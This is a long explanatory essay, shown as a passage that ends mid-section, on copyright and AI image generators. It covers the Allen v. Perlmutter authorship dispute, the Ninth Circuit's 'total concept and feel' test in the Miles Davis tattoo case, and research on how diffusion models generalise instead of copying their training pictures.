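Jason Allen is challenging the U.S. Copyright Office's position in a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 he won an art prize at a state fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney, and then applied to register it without mentioning AI. The Office learned from the press that he had used Midjourney and asked him how he had made the picture. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out his account.

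Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures each time. He chose one, had Midjourney produce variations on it, and accepted one of those. Then he corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the result with other software. He described the kinds of prompts he had used, including those for subject, tone, colour, composition and period, but refused to disclose the wording. He said that disclosing it could make the work seem less impressive, like explaining a magic trick.

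The Office accepted that Allen had added some creative work of his own and offered to register it if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. He declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture, so the Office refused the application. Allen sued in September 2024.

One of Allen's arguments relies on Judge Frank's remark, in the mezzotint case, that a copyist may adopt an accidental variation as his own. Allen argues that he can likewise adopt what Midjourney produced for him. The government replies that Frank was talking about accidents in the copyist's own work, not about adopting someone else's. The government's reading seems better to me, because the engraver's own hand slipped, whereas nothing Allen did with his hand produced the figures in his picture. Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

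He argues more broadly that the user supplies what is new about a picture, such as a heron in front of an orchestra of teapots, and the model merely executes it, as a camera does for a photographer. The Supreme Court accepted in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884) that photographs can have authors even though a machine makes them. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office that a person should count as the author if the person's instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception.

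The government answers that most of the expression comes from the model and from random noise. Sarony posed his sitter, arranged the costume and draperies, and set the light and shade, and anyone could see those choices in the photograph. By contrast, Midjourney turned the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" into twelve pictures with different shapes, greens and eyes. A request for a white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears. Midjourney's guide warned users that if they asked for a party with "no cake", the picture would probably include one.

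I think both sides are partly right. The heron's user supplied the surprising idea but left its expression, such as how the spouts curve and how the light falls on the ice, to the model. So the user may deserve credit for the novelty and still have no copyright. People find this odd because a tourist who points a phone at a sunset for two seconds does get one, but the tourist's choices of where to stand and when to press the button determined what is in the frame.

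The weak part of the government's case is its claim that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and that he could only accept or reject each whole image. Midjourney's variations feature makes new pictures similar in style and composition to the one the user picked, so his choice did shape the next set. The government's case also doesn't account for newer models, including those released from early 2025 that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. A user who tells such a model to move the heron to the left, then dim the sky, then crack the third teapot is making many of the choices that Sarony made.

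Allen asked Judge William Martínez to rule without a trial in August 2025, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The government asked for a ruling in its favour on 16 January 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which tracks coverage of the case, listed no decision as of June.

Courts elsewhere may be more willing to grant copyright. The Beijing Internet Court held in 2023 that a man who had made a picture with Stable Diffusion was the picture's author, because the more than 150 prompts he used and his later adjustments reflected his personal expression. Britain has protected computer-generated works with no human author since 1988, and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as the author. When the British government reviewed that rule in 2022, it found no court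 decisions applying the rule to AI.

### A slice of cheese

In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture in which every visible part came from a model. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of Invoke, which sells image-making software, had made it to show that such a picture could be registered. He began with a generated picture of a stained-glass face. Then he used inpainting, in which the user marks a region of a picture and the model fills it again, and chose among the results. He made roughly 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025).

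The Office rejected the application in August 2024 but reversed its decision five months later. As Harvard Law School's *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) explains, the Office found enough human authorship in how Keirsey had selected, coordinated and arranged the generated pieces. The registration doesn't cover the pieces themselves, so a competitor could probably copy the third eye in the face's forehead into another picture, but couldn't reproduce the whole composition.

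*Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) points out that the finished picture doesn't look very different from the one Keirsey started with, and that the changes took about ten minutes. Effort doesn't count toward copyright, though Allen may reasonably wonder why his 624 prompts got him none. Keirsey also claimed only the arrangement, while Allen claimed the whole image. Under the same principle, a directory's publisher could own a creative selection of telephone numbers but not the numbers themselves.

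It's less clear why choosing one picture from a grid isn't creative when choosing one filling for each of 35 regions is. The Copyright Office reasons that region editing, unlike a prompt, can let the user control where individual elements go. It generally won't register a selection of only two or three elements, and it decides case by case where between three and 35 a series of choices becomes authorship. A registration certificate creates only a presumption that the copyright is valid, which a defendant could challenge in court.

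The Office has registered the human contributions to some other works. Kris Kashtanova made the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with Midjourney pictures, and the Office registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures. Kashtanova later gave a model a hand-drawn mask with roses growing from it. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the human drawing still visible in it. Another applicant had a program redo his photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the Office refused to register the result because his photograph was no longer clearly visible.

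By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI. It treats software that removes a stranger from a photograph as mere assistance, although the software has to generate whatever fills the gap. The law firm Perkins Coie objects that the Office never explained why the choice of what fills the gap is less "expressive" than other choices.

A derivative work must be based on an earlier work, and a picture with no human author isn't a work under the statute, so someone who repaints a generated landscape isn't making a derivative work of it. But if the landscape contains a protected heron from the illustrator's book, the new painting may still be a derivative work of that book.

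### Whose purpose counts?

None of these disputes involved fair use. But a court applying the Warhol decision has to identify the purpose of a particular use, and the arguments about authorship differ on who the author is.

If the user is the author and the model is like a camera, the user's purpose is the natural one to examine. A critic who prompted a model for a parody of the lighthouse portrait could rely on that aim from the start, and the company would look more like a camera maker. Midjourney makes a similar argument, that its service works only at the direction of users. But treating the user as the author would also make users justify copying they never noticed, such as an accidental near-copy of the lighthouse photograph.

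If the model produces most of the expression, the company's purpose matters more, at least for the making of the picture. That purpose is to sell pictures to anyone who asks, which is commercial and close to what illustrators and photo agencies do. In the Allen case the government wrote that "Midjourney translated his instructions into expressive elements", and the film studios could quote this against the company. It wouldn't settle the matter, because authorship and copying are separate questions, and someone who photocopies a novel copies it without becoming an author.

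A fair-use defence does not require authorship, as the thumbnail cases showed. A critic who publishes a generated parody beside an essay can therefore defend the publication by pointing to their own purpose, whatever a court decides about the company behind the image model. If a rival magazine then reprints the parody without the essay, the critic may have no copyright in the image to enforce.

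## Why is likeness judged by eye, and how well does that work?

In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the obscenity conviction of Nico Jacobellis, who had shown Louis Malle's film *Les Amants* in an Ohio cinema. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result. He thought that obscenity laws could punish only hard-core pornography, and that he might never manage to define it, but he wrote, "I know it when I see it." He later regretted how famous the line became, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

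Judges in copyright cases are in much the same position. They have to say whether one picture takes too much of another's expression, and nobody has produced a definition of "too much" that settles hard cases. Stewart could react to the whole film, but someone comparing two pictures for substantial similarity is supposed to disregard everything that anyone may use, such as the subject, the idea and the style. This adds a difficulty, because people don't naturally see pictures that way.

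### A boundary nobody can fix

Learned Hand gave the classic account of the problem in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play about a Jewish man and an Irish Catholic woman whose fathers oppose their marriage. Universal then made a film about feuding Jewish and Irish families whose children marry. Hand pointed out that one can describe a play in more and more general terms by leaving out its incidents, until almost nothing remains but the title. Copyright protects the author's expression but not the ideas behind it, so protection stops somewhere between the most detailed description and the most general. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary," Hand wrote, "and nobody ever can." He ruled for Universal because the film shared little with the play beyond the quarrel, the marriage and the reconciliation.

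Pictures can also be described at different levels of detail. The lighthouse photograph can be described as a portrait, as a portrait of an old lighthouse keeper at dusk, or as a portrait of a keeper looking left under a heavy sky with lamplight on one cheek. A description could even include each crease in his coat. A prompt is usually a general description, and the model supplies the details the prompt leaves out.

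Thirty years later, in *Peter Pan Fabrics v. Martin Weiner* (1960), Hand compared two ornamental patterns printed on dress fabric. He wrote that there was no principle for deciding when an imitator had gone beyond the idea, and that decisions "must therefore inevitably be ad hoc". He still found infringement because, although the patterns differed in detail, an ordinary observer who wasn't looking for the differences would tend to overlook them and find the patterns' appeal the same.

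Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had already given a reason for relying on ordinary observers. In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), a printer had copied a rival's circus posters, and the lower courts had thought mere advertisements unworthy of copyright. Holmes called it "a dangerous undertaking for persons trained only to the law" to be the final judges of a picture's worth. They might reject a Goya or a Manet because it was new, or a popular print because they found it vulgar. Holmes was writing about whether the posters deserved protection, not about likeness. But deciding whether two pictures have the same appeal is also an aesthetic judgement, and judges are no better trained to make it.

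### "Total concept and feel"

American courts generally require a copyright plaintiff to prove separately that the defendant copied and that the defendant copied too much. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a songwriter's suit against Cole Porter, the Second Circuit let experts help with the first and left the second to ordinary listeners.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has developed the most elaborate version of the second step. Judge Anthony Johnstone traced its history in a separate opinion in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). It began with a 1970 case in which a greeting card company proved that a rival's cards closely resembled its own, but the trial judge found that the shared phrases and other elements were each too ordinary to protect. The appeals court reversed because the words, lettering, drawings and layout had to be considered together, and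 the cards were the same "in total concept and feel." At the time, the phrase meant that an author can own an original arrangement of ordinary parts.

In 1977 the same court divided its comparison of McDonald's character Mayor McCheese with H.R. Pufnstuf, from a children's television show, into two parts. The extrinsic part compared features such as subject, setting and materials to determine whether the works shared ideas. In the intrinsic part, the jury decided whether they shared expression, based on an ordinary person's response. The characters differed in clothing, colours and mannerisms, but the court upheld the verdict that McDonald's had captured the feel of the show.

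Over the next decade judges added elements such as theme and mood to the extrinsic list, until it covered nearly everything one could point to in a work. In 1990 the court accepted that the extrinsic part had become an objective comparison of expression. That left the intrinsic part with only the jurors' subjective impression, which the court described as "virtually devoid of analysis". A plaintiff still has to win both parts.

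| | Extrinsic part | Intrinsic part |
|---|---|---|
| Matter for comparison | Protected elements, including an original arrangement of ordinary ones | The overall impression the works make |
| Who decides | A judge, if the answer is clear before trial; otherwise the jury | The jury |
| Expert witnesses | Allowed | Not allowed |
| On appeal | Judges can overturn a finding of infringement | The court has never overturned a jury's finding of no infringement |

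### Miles Davis on an arm

In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik made a portrait of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis with a finger to his lips. He arranged Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted his hair, chose his clothes and lit him dimly against black. In 2017 Katherine Von Drachenberg, a tattoo artist and television star known as Kat Von D, offered a friend who played the trumpet a free tattoo of Davis, and the friend sent Sedlik's photograph to her assistant. Von Drachenberg traced it on a light box, transferred the outline to her friend's arm and did the shading freehand. Her shop posted on social media that the result was "100% exactly the same as the reference", and Sedlik sued.

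The extrinsic part begins by setting aside whatever Sedlik doesn't own, including Davis's face, which is the most noticeable thing in both pictures, and the idea of a musician asking for quiet. Sedlik's particular choices of light, angle, expression and arrangement remain, and these are compared with the tattoo. It has the same angle, expression and finger position, and much the same shadows. Von Drachenberg left out the black background, the clothing, part of a wrist and Sedlik's own reflection in Davis's eyes, and she altered the waves in the hair to suggest movement. Johnstone thought these differences mattered little. Both he and Judge Kim Wardlaw would have found infringement if they could have decided on the protected elements alone.

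For the intrinsic part, the jurors compared the photograph with the tattoo on the man's arm for similarity in total concept and feel. In January 2024 they found that the tattoo, Von Drachenberg's preliminary sketch and four of her social media posts were not similar enough to the photograph to infringe. Sedlik had to win both the extrinsic and intrinsic parts, so this finding was enough to defeat his claim over the tattoo. Four other posts showed the photograph itself beside Von Drachenberg as she worked. She conceded the similarity in those posts, and the jury found fair use.

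Lawyers who looked at the same two pictures disagreed. In Bloomberg Government's *Miles Davis Tattoo Case Turns on Jury Copyright Roles* (2025), Armin Ghiam, a copyright lawyer, called the case "shocking" and said he could hardly see the differences in shading and hairline that the defence relied on. Jessica Silbey, a law professor who joined a brief supporting Von Drachenberg, said it would be "hubris" for appeals judges to think they knew better than a jury that had heard all the evidence.

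People also disagree about the analytical part. Johnstone listed the pose of the fingers among the things the tattoo took. Tushnet (2024), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors in Support of Appellees*, argues that the gesture is too common for anyone to own on its own, and that much of what makes the photograph recognisable is Davis himself. She also cites an experiment in which people judged paintings differently in person and on a screen. The jurors saw the tattoo on skin, but the appeals judges and almost everyone else with an opinion about the case have compared two flat pictures on a page.

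A three-judge panel upheld the verdict on 2 January 2026 because precedent required it, but two of its judges, Wardlaw and Johnstone, urged their court to abandon the intrinsic test. Wardlaw pointed out that it is odd to compare "total concept and feel" when the statute doesn't protect concepts. Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, then ordered a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges and vacated the panel's opinion. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that at the argument, scheduled for late September, Sedlik's lawyer asked the judges to end the intrinsic test. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026) still listed the case on 1 November.

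The decision will bind the judges in the film studios' case against Midjourney and in the artists' case against Stability AI. Under the present rules, a studio could show a jury a generated character with all the protected features of its own character and still lose because the jurors felt the two were different. That probably wouldn't happen with Yoda, but it could easily happen to an illustrator whose drawing a model has redone as a glossy photograph.

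The procedure also favours defendants. A judge can rule for them before trial if the plaintiff's claim fails the extrinsic comparison. JD Supra's *Top Gun and all that jazz* describes a ruling from the same month in which a claim against Paramount failed this way because shared themes and facts weren't enough. A plaintiff can almost never win before trial, since only a jury can normally decide the intrinsic part, and a freelance artist may not be able to pay for a trial.

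### What else people see

Jurors are supposed to compare only the works, but by the time they do, they have heard a good deal about who made each one and how. In *Judging Similarity* (2014), Shyamkrishna Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan tested whether such information affects judgments of similarity. They showed people pairs of images and varied what they told them about each pair. People tended to rate the same pair as more alike when they learned that one image had been copied from the other, or how much work had gone into the original.

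This is awkward for the two-step procedure, because proof of copying comes first and affects the judgement that follows. It could be especially awkward for image developers. A jury that has just seen an artist's painting in the training data will probably see more of that painting in the output than it otherwise would, even if the likeness is the kind any two stormy landscapes share.

Surface differences can also lead people to miss a likeness. The law professor Jamie Lund tested ordinary listeners in *An Empirical Examination of the Lay Listener Test in Music Composition Copyright Infringement*. The law was concerned with the compositions, but the listeners' answers depended heavily on how the pieces were performed. Changes of tempo and instrument could hide a shared tune. Wardlaw had a similar worry about pictures. She thought untrained observers would rarely find a photograph and a tattoo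 alike in feel, however much one took from the other. With an image model, a user can turn a watercolour into a claymation scene in seconds and keep its whole composition.

The law therefore uses experts almost backwards, as the legal scholar Mark Lemley has argued. Experts may testify about whether the defendant copied, which jurors can often work out from the circumstances. But under the intrinsic test, experts may not help jurors separate protected elements from unprotected ones, which jurors aren't trained to do.

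Judgements of whether a use is transformative have a similar weakness, and they matter a great deal in fair-use cases. *Is Transformative Use Eating the World?* (2020), by Clark Asay, Arielle Sloan and Dean Sobczak, studied federal fair-use opinions from 1991 to 2017 and concluded that the concept had come to dominate them. Jiarui Liu's *An Empirical Study of Transformative Use in Copyright Law* (2019) found that it figured in about 90 per cent of recent fair-use decisions. Of the decisive rulings that found a use transformative, 94 per cent held it fair. This doesn't prove that the label caused the outcome, since some judges may have decided the result first and applied the label afterwards. But for most of the years from 1991 to 2017, judges often found transformation by looking at the works, as the Second Circuit did with Richard Prince's collages. The later Warhol decision shifted attention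 to purpose and has probably made judges rely less on looking.

### When people know a machine made it

Several experiments have tested whether people rate a picture lower when they believe AI made it. In *AI-generated vs. Human Artworks*, Martin Ragot, Nicolas Martin and Salomé Cojean (2020) showed paintings to 565 people, telling some that the artist was human and others that it was an AI. The participants rated the paintings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning, and gave higher ratings to the ones they believed were human work. So even a rating of novelty, which seems to call for a comparison with earlier pictures, can depend on who people believe made the picture.

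In *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (2023), Federico Magni, Jiyoung Park and Melody Chao ran four experiments with 2,039 people. Naming an AI as the maker lowered ratings of creativity in some of the experiments but not all. Participants consistently assumed that the AI had made less effort. This assumption accounted for the lower ratings, but copyright doesn't reward effort.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael White and Sheena Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants valued pictures labelled as AI-made less, even when they said they couldn't tell them from human-made ones. They also thought a picture labelled as human-made was more creative when they compared it with one labelled as AI-made. This is the finding most relevant to an infringement trial over an image model, because such a trial consists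 largely of comparisons between AI-made and human-made pictures.

Legally, this shouldn't affect substantial similarity, because a copier's creativity is no excuse. But a juror who thinks that the artist laboured and the machine did nothing may see more copying, and may be less willing to see new expression when considering fair use. The tattoo verdict may show how much a maker's account of her work can matter. Von Drachenberg's jurors knew she had traced the photograph, but they also heard her explain her shading, texture and changes to the hairline, and Ghiam thought her lawyers had done "a phenomenal job" with this. A company whose model made a picture in ten seconds can't give a similar account. However, participants in the labelling experiments were rating art, not reaching a verdict together after a judge's instructions, so the size of the effect on a jury is unknown.

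A judge could reduce some of this bias by having jurors compare the pictures before they hear how the defendant made its own. That would work best where the defendant concedes copying, because otherwise the jury needs that history to decide whether the defendant copied.

### In defence of the eye

Juries apply other standards that nobody can define precisely, such as "reasonable care" in driving cases and "community standards" in obscenity cases. How much one artist may take from another is partly a question about fairness, and Silbey argues that the ordinary observer's role is to bring in shared ideas of right and wrong. If so, we should expect reasonable people to disagree, and their disagreement doesn't show that they are judging badly.

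Judging works by their overall impression can also protect borrowers whose work shares many features with the original. Tushnet gives the example of *The Greatest American Hero*, a television comedy about an ordinary man who acquires powers like Superman's. A list of similarities would have counted heavily against the makers, who had plainly based the character on Superman. The Second Circuit found no infringement because what they added changed the overall impression. The same reasoning could protect a generated picture that borrows several details from an illustrator but gives a different overall impression.

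A fixed rule for likeness would also be easier to evade. Changing 30 per cent of a picture does not automatically make it legal, though many people believe it does, and such a rule would let someone change the background and keep the face. An image model would make evasion much easier, because a user could generate hundreds of variations and publish the first one that passed, whether the rule relied on a list of features or a computed similarity score. Users cannot do this reliably when only a jury can apply the standard.

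These are good arguments for letting people judge by eye, but they don't justify the way the Ninth Circuit does it. Juries in negligence cases can hear from experts, which the intrinsic test doesn't allow. Justice Stewart said he knew obscenity when he saw it, but he was one of several justices who examined the film themselves and reversed a conviction. Under the intrinsic test, if a jury doesn't see the likeness in a traced picture, no court will re-examine the pictures.

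According to a review in Jotwell, Bruce Boyden's *The Grapes of Roth* (2024) argues that "total concept and feel" can work when an expert explains a decision already made but fails as a jury instruction, and that jurors need more specific questions about what is protected. Law, disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes another proposal, in which the judge rules on which elements are protected before the case reaches the jury, and the jurors decide only whether the defendant materially copied them.

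For the heron conducting teapots, the judge would list the monocle, the patches and the lean as the illustrator's expression, and the jurors would look for those in the generated picture. They would still judge by eye, and an appeals court could check the list. But to include the lean, the judge would have to decide whether it is expression or just a way for a bird to stand, and the dispute over Davis's fingers suggests that judges and scholars won't agree about that either.

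## How can a model trained to reproduce pictures make one it never saw?

Jurors see only the finished pictures, but lawyers also argue about how the model made them. The artists suing Stability AI called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool" in their first complaint, while Midjourney says that its model has absorbed patterns and makes each picture from scratch. Researchers have studied the question closely since about 2023, mostly with small models and tiny pictures. They start from the mathematical result that a diffusion model performing its training task perfectly could return only pictures from its training data.

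### Adding noise and taking it away

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness or colour of each pixel. Developers add noise to the picture by changing each number by a random amount. The typical size of these amounts is the noise level, written σ. At a low noise level a portrait looks grainy, and at a high one it looks like television static.

The network, the part of the program whose settings change during training, receives the noisy picture and estimates the original. The training software subtracts the estimate from the original pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. It then changes the settings slightly to reduce this error, and repeats the process with many pictures at many noise levels. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, write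 the objective as the average of ‖x − f(y)‖², where x is the original picture, y is the noisy one and f(y) is the network's estimate. This objective does not reward the network for producing a new picture.

Training a network to minimise squared error favours predictions that blend the possible pictures. Suppose a noisy portrait could equally well have come from a picture of a woman facing left or one of a woman facing right. A network that always predicts "left" will be badly wrong half the time, so the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a faint overlay of both.

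To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and has the network estimate the clean picture behind it. It moves the noisy picture a small step towards that estimate, which removes some of the noise, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. The first estimates are blurry because almost any picture could lie behind so much noise. Later steps settle the layout and then the details.

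### What a perfect model would return

For a finite collection of training pictures, there is an exact formula for the estimate with the smallest average error. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, give it as a weighted average of all N training pictures, x₁ to x_N:

estimate(y, σ) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N), where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The term ‖y − xᵢ‖² measures how far the noisy picture is from training picture i, so the nearest training pictures get the largest weights. The noise level determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

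Suppose the training data consists of two pictures, each three pixels by three, one all black and one all white. Write black as −1, mid-grey as 0 and white as +1. A noisy picture whose nine numbers add up to 2 is slightly lighter than mid-grey overall, and the formula gives these estimates for it:

| Noise level σ | Weight of the white picture | Weight of the black picture | Estimate for every pixel |
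|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% | 0.02 (mid-grey) |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 (light grey) |
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 (nearly white) |
| 0.5 | over 99.9999% | under 0.0001% | 1.00 (white) |

Each step moves the noisy picture towards an estimate lighter than mid-grey. This makes the picture lighter, which raises the white picture's weight at the next step. By the time the noise is gone, the picture is pure white. Noise that starts out slightly dark ends as pure black. Except in an exact tie, no starting noise leads to a grey picture or to one that is half black and half white.

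This argument holds for any number of training pictures. A perfect model trained on 2.3 billion of them would return one at random. If the user typed a prompt, Kaiser and Kollmann's formula would average only the training pictures that matched it, and the model would return one of those.

So whenever a diffusion model makes a new picture, its network has fallen short of the objective. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that in 2025 Bertrand and colleagues ruled out the randomness in training as the cause. They concluded that generalisation happens precisely when the network fails to fit the best solution. But a badly trained network also falls short, and it produces mush, so researchers want to know why good networks fall short in a way that produces a convincing lighthouse.

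### Many small pieces

An influential answer comes from *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024). A convolutional network applies the same small calculation at every point of a picture, so its estimate for a pixel depends only on the patch of pixels around it, and not on where in the picture that patch lies.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimate under both limits. It is a weighted average like the one above, but computed separately for each pixel. The average for a pixel includes every patch of every training picture, wherever the patch sits in the picture, and gives more weight to patches that closely resemble the pixel's surroundings. Pixels that are far apart can therefore be based on different training pictures.

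When the training pictures are the black one and the white one and the patches are three pixels by three, every finished pixel is still black or white, but it only has to match the majority colour of its own patch. A lone white pixel on black fails. The pixels of a white band two pixels wide pass, because six of the nine pixels in each patch centred on the band are white. A picture 32 pixels wide can be divided into 16 such bands, each either black or white. That allows 65,536 different pictures from two training pictures, and other arrangements are possible too.

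Kamb and Ganguli call these outputs patch mosaics. The name is slightly misleading, because the model copies the colours of single pixels rather than whole patches. Each finished pixel takes the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings.

The theory requires no training, only the training pictures and a patch size for each stage of generation. Kamb and Ganguli set the patch size by measuring real networks, and found that it shrinks as generation proceeds. They then gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the outputs using r², a score on which 1 means a perfect prediction. For the best-predicted networks, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 on collections of handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and faces.

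The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels across, so one part of the picture can become a sleeve even though nothing in its patch shows how many sleeves there are elsewhere.

This is unusually strong evidence, because the formula predicts individual pictures and not just their general look. But the pictures were tiny, and many diffusion models also use attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their formula on one such network, the median r² over 100 pictures fell to 0.77, though the formula for a perfect model scored only 0.48. In the largest group of outputs, the network seemed to have made a coherent object out of the jumble that the formula predicted.

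Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, later tested more advanced networks, including some with attention. The patch account fit these networks best early in training. Agreement peaked at a median r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined.

They also derived that a patch-based model starts to copy when a noisy patch carries enough information to identify the training picture it came from. Identifying one picture among 2.3 billion takes about 31 bits, or 31 yes-or-no answers. A small or very noisy patch carries less, and a whole clear picture carries far more. Hunt and colleagues found that networks early in training use patches about as large as they can be without copying.

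The patch account is less accurate where no training patch is a good match. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, applied it to models in which each pixel has one of a few fixed values. On small photographs with eight possible values, the formula's first choice for a pixel agreed with the trained network's 92 per cent of the time when patches were three pixels wide, but only 82 per cent when they were seven pixels wide. A seven-pixel-wide patch can take about 10⁴⁴ forms, and there were only 5,000 training pictures, so close matches must have been rare. The network still produces an estimate in such cases, but the formula predicts it less accurately. Bechara and colleagues found that the gap narrows with more training data.

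### Two models that draw the same face

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much the particular training pictures matter. They divided a collection of celebrity photographs into two sets with no pictures in common, removed duplicates, and trained one network on each set. Then they started both networks from the same noise.

Two networks, each trained on its own set of up to 100 pictures, returned near-copies of those pictures. With 1,000 pictures each, the outputs resembled a training picture but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, and it did not resemble any picture in either training set.

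Such a face can't depend much on any one photograph, since the other network produced it without that photograph. Kadkhodaie and colleagues think the networks have learned something general about pictures. They found that each network removes noise by keeping patterns that follow the contours and smooth areas of the picture it is processing and suppressing the rest. The networks did this even on artificial pictures for which it wasn't the best method, which suggests that this behaviour comes partly from the networks' design.

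The matching faces show that the outputs don't depend on a particular collection, but they don't show whether the process was learning or the cutting and pasting of the mosaic theory. Hunt and colleagues repeated the experiment on two separate sets of pictures, using both trained networks and their patch formula, and all the outputs from the same noise were very similar. If two large collections contain nearly the same small patches, models that follow patches will also converge.

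As the training set grows, a model shifts gradually from copying pictures to making new ones. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sets of 10 to 100,000 photographs and measured how much an output reveals about which set its network learned from. This measure fell steadily as the sets grew, and the shift out of copying took more than a tenfold increase in data. Networks trained on mid-sized sets made new but blurred pictures, and realistic new ones required still more data.

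### Copying takes longer to learn

The size of the collection also affects how long a developer can train a model before copying begins. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted an output as memorised if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

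The networks began to make good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures they were trained on. They began to copy their training pictures after roughly 300 steps per picture, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and about 3 million for 10,000. A network trained on a large collection can therefore make good pictures for a long time before it starts copying. Larger networks reached both stages sooner.

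When Bonnaire and colleagues used every picture at every training step, the delay before copying still grew in proportion to the collection, so it can't be only that the network processes each picture less often when there are more of them. They think the cause is that copying requires the network to learn abrupt relationships, which networks learn more slowly than smooth ones. In the example of the black and white pictures, a small change in a nearly clean picture can switch the perfect model's answer from one picture to the other.

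In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) argue that big commercial models rarely copy largely because their developers stop training long before copying would begin. They want researchers to study what a model learns before that point, which current theories don't explain. In their experiments, training on more images delayed copying and improved the pictures. A larger network made copying start sooner but also improved the pictures, so a simple ratio of network size to data can't explain both copying and picture quality.

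They also found that the standard quality scores barely distinguished a network that made new pictures from one that made copies. These scores compare a batch of outputs as a whole with a batch of real pictures, so copies of real pictures score well. A good score is therefore no evidence that a developer's model doesn't copy.

*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* is much less confident than Marion and Wu, and calls it unresolved whether diffusion models "truly generalise at all". The disagreement is partly about words. Marion and Wu separate novelty, meaning that outputs aren't copies, from fidelity, meaning that they match the kind of picture the training data came from. Random noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and a copy has the reverse. There is good evidence that models avoid copying, but much less agreement about how they achieve novelty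 and fidelity together.

### The same thousand faces

If limits on the network create new pictures, the choice of network should matter a great deal. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained versions of one common design on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and had them all generate pictures from the same noise. The versions differed in details such as how many times the network shrinks the picture while processing it. Each time it does so, a wider area of the picture can influence each pixel.

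The standard version shrinks the picture three times and made fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly returned copies of training pictures, and one that shrinks it twice made badly distorted faces. Reducing the network's capacity in another way produced blurred faces, even though each pixel could draw on as wide an area as in the standard version. One of the simpler models, which was of a different type, made copies from some starting noise and entirely new faces from other noise.

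Levine and Weiss conclude that neither the data nor the use of small patches can by itself explain how a model makes new pictures, and that the network's design has to suit the kind of picture it is learning. They acknowledge that their collection was small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a model trained on billions of pictures would respond to the same changes. It does show that copying can depend on an engineering decision that users and artists never see.

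In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trace image models' use of nearby pixels to the training data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so a network trained to reduce its error will rely on them whatever its design. The researchers showed that even a simple linear formula, fitted to the same pictures, draws on much the same neighbourhoods. On specialised collections, these areas looked very different. Other work challenges this account and emphasises the network's design, but the two views may conflict less than they seem to. The data can determine which pixels are useful, while the design still determines how much of that information the network can use, and so whether it can identify a single training picture.

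### Resemblance short of copying

Bonnaire's results suggest that a model makes good new pictures first and copies much later. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found a stage in between. They trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 small images of faces and compared the pictures the networks generated from the same noise.

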